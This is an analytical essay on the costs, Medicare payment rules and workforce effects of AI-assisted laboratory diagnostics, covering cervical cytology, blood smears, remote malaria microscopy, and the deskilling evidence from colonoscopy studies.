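In *Cost‐Effectiveness of Computer‐Assisted Cytology in a Primary hrHPV‐Based Cervical Cancer Screening Programme* (2024), Olthof, Kaljouw and colleagues used a model to compare slide reading assisted by the older ThinPrep imager with the usual Dutch practice, in which a technician reads the slide and proposes a result, then signs it out jointly with a pathologist. The researchers, who declare no conflicts of interest, simulated 10 million women under 198 combinations of cost and accuracy.

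The result depended mainly on how much each test saved and on CIN1, a mild change that often clears without treatment. Finding more CIN1 leads to unnecessary referrals.

| Saving per test | When assisted reading is less cost-effective than manual |
|---|---|
| None | If it detects any more CIN1 |
| €2 | If it detects at least 4% more CIN1 |
| €4 | If it detects at least 6% more CIN1 |
| €6 or more | Never |

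Olthof and colleagues conclude that assisted reading is likely to be cost-effective in the Netherlands. They also cite a 2023 Chinese model in which AI-assisted cytology every five years could be more cost-effective than manual cytology. But the Dutch conclusion depends on some generous assumptions, including that detection of CIN3, the severe precancerous change, would stay the same or rise by up to 4 percent. MAVARIC, which the paper does not cite, found assisted reading 5 percent less sensitive for CIN3+, and none of the Dutch model's 198 scenarios covers the possibility of a similar loss in the Netherlands.

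The model also compares reading methods by their average cost per quality-adjusted life year (a year of life weighted by health). Manual reading costs €209 per woman and gains 2,288 of these years per 100,000 women compared with no screening, or about €9,135 per year gained. If assisted reading saved €1 per woman but lost 10 of those years per 100,000 women, its average would be slightly lower, at about €9,131, and it would rank as more cost-effective. Yet the programme would save only €10,000 for each quality-adjusted year lost, a poor exchange for a health service willing to pay €20,000 to gain one.

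The Dutch model accounts for review time through savings of 37.5 to 55 percent, taken from four studies published between 2006 and 2009. Olthof and colleagues do not include verification or monitoring in their list of costs. They assume that leasing the imager costs about as much as the current equipment, and say that buying it would cost about as much as one full-time post for a year. They recommend training and quality assurance, whose costs would also reduce the savings.

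### Blood smears, culture plates and tissue

Reviewing blood smears is cheap. At $0.75 a minute, the 55 seconds per smear that Xing and colleagues measured would cost about $0.69. If removing review caused one missed leukaemia that cost $100,000, it would cancel the savings from about 145,000 smears. Doubling the review time would add another $0.69 per smear. Junior technologists missed a fifth of the blasts even with the AI, so a laboratory should probably consider giving them more time before it considers cutting review.

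A person can dismiss an empty culture plate very quickly, so skipping that review saves little per plate. Suppose a microbiologist takes 20 seconds to see that a urine plate has no growth, and 70 percent of plates have none. Discarding those plates unread saves 25 cents each, or about 18 cents averaged over all plates. A plate reader that costs more than 18 cents per plate loses money on that task. It may still be worthwhile if it also sorts the positive plates or lets the laboratory report results at night.

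Fixed costs are larger for tissue, and a pathologist's time costs more than a technologist's. Cheaper hardware helps only if the software is accurate enough. According to LabMedica, BlurryScope, a research microscope built for under $650 at the University of California, Los Angeles, uses deliberately rapid, blurred scans to score HER2, a protein that guides breast-cancer treatment. In blinded tests on 284 tissue samples, it was nearly 80 percent accurate across the standard scores. It would make *F* very small, but if about one score in five is wrong, a pathologist still has to review nearly everything, so *r* stays close to 1.

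AI can also lengthen a pathologist's work. Fiegl reports in CAP TODAY that the College of American Pathologists (CAP) told Medicare, the US public insurer for older and disabled people, that AI may produce large amounts of extra data for physicians to interpret and validate. CAP was arguing against a pay cut, so it had an interest in the claim, but the risk is real. If an algorithm measures ten features of a tumour and the old report contained three, somebody has to decide what the other seven mean. A study that times only the original task will miss that work.

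### How Medicare pays for the work

Medicare pays for most outpatient laboratory tests at prices set in a national list, the Clinical Laboratory Fee Schedule. The price of a test is the same however long the laboratory spends reviewing the result, so the laboratory keeps any money it saves by cutting review and covers the cost of any review it adds.

In July 2026, CMS proposed to take ten codes off this list. The codes cover algorithms that analyse data a laboratory has already produced, such as software that reads a scanned tissue slide. CMS calls this "software as a medical service". For hospital outpatients, CMS would pay through its payment groups for new technology, according to Reed Smith's *CMS proposes an interim payment policy for software as a medical service*. Elsewhere, Medicare's regional contractors would set the price, as Discoveries in Health Policy's *Tying Together* (2026)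 explains.

CMS maintained that such analysis needs no CLIA laboratory and wanted to treat it like software that reads a CT scan. It also found the cost of proprietary algorithms hard to judge by its usual methods for laboratory tests (Discoveries in Health Policy, 2026). CAP opposed the move, and AABB (2026), the professional association for blood banking and transfusion, warned that it could shift costs to patients and providers. The proposed hospital rule set prices for four new algorithm codes in its tables but did not discuss them in the text (Discoveries in Health Policy, 2026), so hospitals had little basis for judging whether those prices allowed for any human review.

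CMS largely kept its plan in the final rules, which appeared in November and take effect on 1 January 2027. Discoveries in Health Policy's *Two Authors, Two Books on Digital Pathology* (2026), a page of blog entries, includes a summary of them written by the AI model Claude, so laboratories should check their own codes in the rules. According to the summary:

- Fourteen codes leave the laboratory fee schedule, up from the proposed ten.
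- Outside hospitals, CMS will set national prices instead of leaving them to contractors.
- Prices for 2027 follow the 2026 laboratory rates, rounded to fit fixed payment bands, so the amounts barely change at first.
- Patients now share the cost, which they do not do for tests on the laboratory schedule. At Medicare's usual 20 percent, a patient would owe $80 for a $400 analysis.
- CMS has decided where it will pay for future codes of this kind, but not how it will price them.

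The change probably does not affect a classifier that helps a technologist produce an ordinary blood count, because that software is part of the test. It matters more for tissue analysis that a laboratory bills separately. The payment for that analysis is fixed, so a hospital receives no more for checking and monitoring the algorithm carefully than for doing the minimum.

Medicare may also pay less for ordinary tests. El Cronista's *Medicare proposes lab payment cuts for 2027* (2026) reports that preliminary rates for 2027 would eventually cut payments by an average of 16 percent for chemistry tests and 19.3 percent for microbiology tests. The law limits the cut to any test to 15 percent a year from 2027 to 2029. For a test that pays $10, a 15 percent cut is $1.50, slightly more than the invented laboratory saves per specimen by moving from full to selective review. A laboratory facing such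 cuts may reduce review to balance its budget, regardless of the evidence on missed cases.

Pathologists face a smaller reduction. CAP's *Advocacy Update* (2026) estimated that Medicare's proposed 2027 physician fees would lower pathology payments by about 2.42 percent, partly because a temporary increase was due to expire.

### What large and small laboratories can conclude

A high-volume laboratory can spread the cost of scanners, verification and audits over so many specimens that staff time and errors become its main costs. Its most useful step is to measure its own review times separately for cases the software would release and cases it would refer. MAVARIC suggests finding a narrow group of specimens that the software can safely release, and auditing those, before asking readers to work faster. Where a missed case could be a leukaemia, full review may be worth the extra $1.35 it costs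 in the invented example.

A small laboratory has less reason to buy a scanner to save labour. It could ask a vendor for a single fee per specimen that covers equipment, software and support. In the invented example, full review costs less than manual reading if the fee is below $2.25, and selective review costs less if the fee is below $3.60. The laboratory would still have to add the cost of its own verification and audits. Rules that check results from an existing analyser are likely to be cheaper to start with, since they need no scanner.

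Falling prices could make this harder for small laboratories. In the same Discoveries in Health Policy entries, the consultant Bruce Quinn argues that Medicare's new rates for routine tests largely reflect the discounted contracts of Labcorp and Quest, the two biggest US laboratory companies. A small laboratory would then be paid a price set by companies that spread their fixed costs over far more specimens.

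Saving money may also be the wrong test for a small laboratory. If nobody on the night shift can confidently recognise a blast, the realistic alternative to an AI-assisted smear may be to send the sample by courier to another hospital and wait until the next day for an answer. The comparison should then include the courier's fee and the effects of the delay, and the tool could be worth having even if it saves no technologist time.

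## How AI assistance changes the skills and authority of laboratory staff

A night-shift technologist who is unsure how to recognise a blast may be able to report more smears with a classifier. But the technologist may be no better at recognising blasts unaided, and may have no authority to overrule the classifier. Saying that AI "empowers" laboratory staff can therefore mean that they can do more work with it, that their own skills improve, or that they have more authority, and a laboratory can measure each of these separately.

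| Measure | What a laboratory could record |
|---|---|
| Wider scope of practice | Tests that staff now perform or interpret but did not before |
| Better unaided skill | Share of cells that staff classify correctly without AI, before and after adoption |
| Power to override or stop the tool | Who may change an answer or suspend the tool without asking, and how often they do |
| A say in choosing it | Whether technologists took part in the trial and could reject the product |
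| Less repetitive work | Weekly hours spent confirming routine results, compared with hours on difficult cases and teaching |

An AI tool can improve one aspect of laboratory work and harm another. In the MAVARIC trial, assisted readers got through more slides but generally found the work more monotonous. Xing and colleagues found that technologists identified more blasts with AI, but this result reflects their performance while assisted, not what they had learned.

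### Wider scope of practice

Some evidence suggests that AI can let technical staff do work that doctors usually do. In *Rapid and Efficient Screening of Helicobacter pylori in Gastric Samples*, a pathology technician and a biotechnologist used an algorithm, after basic training, to look for the bacterium in stomach biopsies. They were as efficient and quick as a pathology resident, a doctor in specialist training. The comparison was very small, apparently with one person in each role. The paper also cites an international panel of experts, most of whom expected technicians to take a direct part in AI-assisted diagnosis, although the panel did not reach a consensus.

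The change could be larger in primary care laboratories, which do simple tests for outpatients. *AI-Supported Digital Microscopy Diagnostics in Primary Health Care Laboratories* (von Bahr, Suutala and colleagues, 2026) reports that a laboratory technician generally runs them while a pathologist supervises from a distance. The paper is a scoping review, which maps the research on a subject without pooling the results. The researchers searched four databases in October 2024, screened 3,403 papers and included 22.

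Of the 22 studies, 12 analysed blood, four urine, two stool and one sputum, and the other three analysed cells from the mouth or cervix. Eight looked for malaria. On a standard checklist, 15 studies had a low risk of bias, while the other seven had methodological problems or gave too little information. The checklist did not cover one common weakness, testing a model on samples from the same collection used to train it.

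Von Bahr and colleagues judged AI-supported microscopy comparable to the reference method for most targets, but they counted sensitivity and specificity above 80 percent as comparable. A test with 80 percent specificity gives a false positive result for one in five people without the disease.

Seven studies allowed a comparison with manual microscopy, most by checking both methods against a third, such as a DNA test. The schistosomes in the table are parasitic worms.

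| Target | Sensitivity, AI | Sensitivity, manual | Specificity, AI | Specificity, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria, Sudan | 90.2% | 89.3% | 96.2% | 100% |
| Malaria, two parasite species | 83–93.9% | 67–69.9% | 94–97.6% | 97–98.7% |
| Malaria, Peru, first site | 72% | 68% | 85% | 100% |
| Malaria, Peru, second site | 52% | 42% | 70% | 97% |
| Schistosome eggs in urine | 62.9% | 61.9% | 78.8% | 96.4% |
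| Intestinal parasites | 86% | 81% | 100% | 100% |
| Abnormal cells from the mouth | 89% | 59% | 100% | 67% |
| Cells and particles in urine | 71% or more | 94% or more | 88% or more | 93% or more |

The AI-supported method was more sensitive in six of the seven studies, counting the Peruvian sites as one study. Two of the six gains were only about one percentage point, and the largest came from a study with 30 samples. Specificity was lower in four of those six studies, so some of the extra sensitivity may have come from calling more samples positive. People checked the AI's findings in the Sudanese study and the two-species study, so those figures don't measure the software alone.

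### Who checks the result where there is no expert

In the Sudanese study, human reviewers checked what the software had marked as parasites, which increased specificity by 29.5 percent and reduced sensitivity by 0.9 percent. If these are percentage points, the software alone had a specificity of about 67 percent.

If a clinic with similar software tested 1,000 patients, 100 of whom had malaria, the software would flag about 390, including about 300 without the disease. A human check would remove roughly 265 of these false alarms but wrongly dismiss one true case. A clinic where nobody can recognise the parasite has to do without this check, train its technician, or send the images elsewhere.

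Remote checking need not take long. The same group studied intestinal worms in von Bahr, Suutala and colleagues' *AI-supported versus manual microscopy of Kato-Katz smears*. According to LabMedica's *AI supported microscopy improves detection of intestinal parasite infections*, the study compared manual microscopy, AI alone and AI with expert checking on 704 stool samples. AI with expert checking was the most accurate. The software took about 15 minutes per sample and the expert about one. At that rate, an expert could check the 390 flagged malaria samples in six and a half hours. The experts in the stool study were local, though, so it doesn't show how well the method would work remotely.

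A slow internet connection could cancel much of the time saved. In the studies that von Bahr and colleagues reviewed, uploading took 10 to 40 minutes for a cervical slide and 10 to 20 minutes for a stool smear. The remote expert sees only what the scanner photographed. Staff prepared the samples entirely by hand in 12 of the 22 studies, and poor preparation can make the AI less accurate. Scanning a smaller area saves time but may miss sparse parasites.

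A reviewer who checks only positive results also cannot catch infections that the software missed. In the malaria example, the reviewer would never see the results of about nine infected patients. Von Bahr and colleagues suggest also reviewing borderline negatives.

Remote review widens what the clinic can offer, but the local technician may end up only preparing slides and loading the scanner. To have some authority over results, the technician needs permission to hold any result that does not fit the patient and to prepare another smear. The remote expert could also return corrected images for teaching. *Development of Machine‐Assisted, Human‐Centred Bone Marrow Cell Classification* notes that saved classifications, which anyone can check and revise, help with teaching and professional development.

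Remote work might make the reviewers' job more attractive. According to *Proceedings of the Clinical Microbiology Open 2024*, laboratory scientists have few chances to work remotely.

### How skills could fade

Most white cells on a smear are easy to classify. Technologists who look at thousands of them learn how much normal cells vary between patients and stains, which makes abnormal cells easier to notice. If software releases normal smears without review, technologists get less practice. They may read more slowly, mistake normal variation for disease, or miss a subtle change when the software is down. If technologists review every smear, they still see the normal cells, but confirming the software's label may take less thought than choosing one themselves.

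AI assistance could first change the role of laboratory staff in counting neutrophils, the most common white blood cells. *A critical analysis of CellaVision systems in the modern hematology laboratory* (Panozzo, Ramnarain and colleagues, 2025) describes a Danish analysis of 4,354 samples in which the analyser's neutrophil count was very close to the count after human correction. Panozzo and colleagues suggest that laboratories could report the uncorrected count as a preliminary result.

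Using the software's uncorrected count as the final one would be quicker, but trainees would get less practice at telling mature neutrophils from their immature forms. Even specialists find these forms difficult. Five morphologists' counts of promyelocytes, an early stage, ranged from almost uncorrelated with a reference count to very closely correlated. Trainees who depend on the software may never acquire this skill, and older colleagues could lose it.

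Selective review might instead improve some skills, because staff see a higher proportion of abnormal specimens. An experienced technologist might benefit from seeing more of the difficult cells, but a beginner still needs to see plenty of normal ones for comparison.

There is little evidence on whether AI strengthens or erodes the skills of laboratory staff. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review that covers clinicians more widely, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, which was of colonoscopy. Showing deskilling in a laboratory would require measuring how well the same technologists perform without AI, both before and after the laboratory adopts it.

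The baseline matters because unaided skill already varies a lot. Panozzo and colleagues cite a study that compared 73 technologists in five laboratories with an expert reference. The squared correlation, where 1 is perfect, was 0.87 for neutrophils but only 0.41 for monocytes and 0.32 for basophils, both less common cells. A laboratory that first tests its staff a year after buying a classifier could not tell whether any weakness it found predated the classifier.

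### What happened in colonoscopy

The Polish study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Adenomas are growths that can turn into cancer. Four centres had introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen during the examination. The study included only colonoscopies done without the AI, in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it.

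The 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies before (28.4 percent) and 145 of 648 after (22.4 percent). The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for other factors.

The study was not randomised and covered only three months before and three months after, in one country. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that seasonal variation, other changes over time or a different mix of patients could explain the fall.

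A later Norwegian trial found no such decline (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI, and recorded how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
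|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors showed a statistically significant improvement with AI. Neither group differed significantly between the first and last phases, so the trial found neither lasting learning nor deskilling, but it was too small to rule out deskilling. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors is compatible with a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

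The two studies also measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may be temporary and disappear after doctors stop using AI. Even temporary deskilling would matter to a laboratory whose software fails overnight, because its technologists would have to read smears unaided straight after months of assisted work.

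Colonoscopy is only partly comparable to a technologist's work, because the doctor searches a moving picture while handling an instrument, whereas the technologist classifies still images and can go back to them. The comparison with assisted cervical screening is closer, since software directs the reader's attention in both. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which doctors' eyes travelled less when AI marked polyps, and a cytotechnologist who gets used to software-selected fields might similarly search the rest of a slide less well.

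### Vacancies and where the saved time goes

US laboratories are short of staff. AABB's *ASCP Publishes Results of 2024 Vacancy Survey* (2025) reports vacancy rates from 7.7 percent in cytogenetics to 28.5 percent in anatomic pathology. The survey, by the American Society for Clinical Pathology (ASCP), received 1,027 responses from managers and human resources staff. Vacancy rates were lower than in 2022 but higher than before the pandemic. ASCP's *AI, Staffing Pressures, and a Shifting Workforce* (2025) cites projections of more than 24,000 openings a year, against about 8,800 graduates from training programmes.

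Staff shortages can also lower the qualifications of the people who review the AI's output. *Planning for the future of the American Society for Microbiology's Health Unit* reports that 52.8 percent of respondents in microbiology laboratories were required to hire certified people for technical roles in 2024, down from 64.0 percent in 2022. Nothing links that fall to AI, but it makes it harder to assume that staff have the skills to work without AI.

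Only 17.4 percent of ASCP's respondents used AI in their laboratories. Most laboratories had seen no staffing changes because of AI. Those that had seen changes mostly trained existing staff or hired people who knew something about AI. These answers are now two years old. ASCP's next survey was open until 30 April 2026, according to AABB's *ASCP Launches 2026 Vacancy Survey* (2026).

Staff may not keep the time they save, even when no one is dismissed. A laboratory can cut vacant posts, take on more tests, or do both. Jordyn Justice, a laboratory scientist, tells MLO in *Higher salaries persistent pressures* (2026) that automation brings more tests, analysers and samples to the same number of staff, who must also do more maintenance, monitoring and troubleshooting.

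The UK's professional body for biomedical scientists, IBMS (2026), wants staff to use the time AI saves for complex cases, quality assurance and training. It cites a model, from a study led by its own vice-president, in which AI-assisted cervical screening cuts slide review and reporting time by about 69 percent. Someone who spends 20 hours a week on this work would gain nearly 14. The model estimates only how much time AI could free, so a laboratory would have to record staff hours by task before and after adoption to find out how staff use that time.

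Verifying and monitoring AI could become skilled work, with technologists choosing test cases, investigating drift and deciding when to suspend a tool. It could also become unpaid work added to a full day. In MLO's survey of 406 laboratory professionals, only 31 percent thought they had adequate opportunities for advancement. Brittany Teeter, a laboratory director, recommends career tracks in areas such as quality and informatics for people who do not want to become managers. AI monitoring would fit either track if it came with paid hours and authority.

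### Who chooses the tool and who can stop it

Laboratory leaders who choose AI tools may be more comfortable with them than the staff who use them. The Association of Public Health Laboratories' *Understanding Artificial Intelligence in Public Health Laboratories* (2026) reports a survey of 393 association members in July and August 2025. Among laboratory and scientific staff, 46 percent were uncomfortable or very uncomfortable using AI, compared with 18 percent of directors and other executives. Nearly half of all respondents did not know whether their leaders supported AI.

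About 36 percent of APHL's respondents were worried about job displacement, whereas ASCP found that very few laboratories considered job loss a major concern. ASCP asked managers and human resources staff, which may explain part of the difference. APHL asked about AI in general, and its respondents were most familiar with chatbots, so their answers are weak evidence of opinions about cell classifiers.

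Training may make staff more willing to use AI. Dark Daily's *ASCP 2024 Vacancy Survey Shows Laboratory Staffing Shortages Persist Despite Pandemic-Era Gains* quotes ASCP's finding that enthusiasm was higher where staff were proficient with AI, though staff who were already enthusiastic may have become proficient by adopting it first. Willingness to use AI also doesn't give technologists a say in whether the laboratory buys it. They have a real say if they can test a product on their own smears and their objections can stop the purchase.

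Surveys have focused on vacancies and attitudes, so they offer little evidence about staff's authority to override or stop a tool. A laboratory could test this on an ordinary night shift by asking the technologist on duty to suspend automatic release, then recording how long it takes and whether they have to phone a supervisor. It could also check whether supervisors reverse technologists' corrections, and whether technologists who often correct the AI face complaints about their speed.

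### Unaided practice, tests and training

The most direct protection against deskilling is to have technologists read some smears without AI. In one timing study that Panozzo and colleagues cite, scientists averaged 80 minutes for 30 white-cell differentials with CellaVision and 174 minutes by hand, a difference of about three minutes per smear. If ten technologists each read 40 smears a day, four of them unaided, the extra work would take about ten hours a week in total, or a quarter of a full-time post.

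Working without the AI may take less extra time for experienced staff. In another study, an experienced technologist took 1.5 minutes per slide with the system and 1.4 without it, while a less experienced one took 3.0 minutes with it and 4.1 without it. The laboratory could also hide the AI's labels until the technologist has classified the cells, but technologists would still need to do some work at the microscope to prepare for a breakdown.

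US laboratories already have to assess staff competency every year and could do part of the assessment without AI. The test needs enough cells to detect a decline. Suppose a technologist's ability to recognise blasts falls from 80 to 70 percent. With 50 blasts in each test, random variation could easily hide a decline of that size or produce an apparent one. With 200, the decline would be statistically significant more often than not. At five seconds per cell, 200 blasts take about 17 minutes. The test would take longer than that because it also needs other cell types, so that "blast" isn't always the right answer.

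Training should cover the tool's known errors. Panozzo and colleagues report that one CellaVision system detected blasts in every patient in a group of 34 with leukaemia or a related disorder, but often labelled lymphoid blasts as lymphocytes. The software also has no category for the abnormal promyelocytes found in one type of leukaemia that can cause early, fatal bleeding. In another study, its red-cell program detected spherocytes (abnormally round red cells) in only about one in ten of the samples that contained them, although there were few such samples.

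Practice on such images is likely to be more useful than a written list, since information about the algorithm made no significant difference in the Gleason experiment. Laboratories could test whether the training worked by planting errors.

| Remedy | Extra hours a year for ten technologists |
|---|---|
| Reading one smear in ten unaided | About 500 |
| Two tests a year with 200 blasts each | About 6, plus time for the other cells |
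| Two one-hour sessions on known errors | 20, plus preparation |

These figures assume 240 working days a year. On the same assumptions, the classifier saves about 5,000 hours a year, and the remedies use a little over a tenth of that time.

Laboratories may still struggle to find time for training. Some of MLO's respondents described training after their shifts or watching webinars while managing heavy workloads. One had access to courses but could not leave the laboratory to attend. The Royal College of Pathologists asks for protected time to train clinicians in AI in its *House of Lords Science & Technology Committee consultation* (2026). Technologists need protected time too, and a laboratory can provide it by subtracting training hours from the tool's expected savings before deciding whether to buy it.
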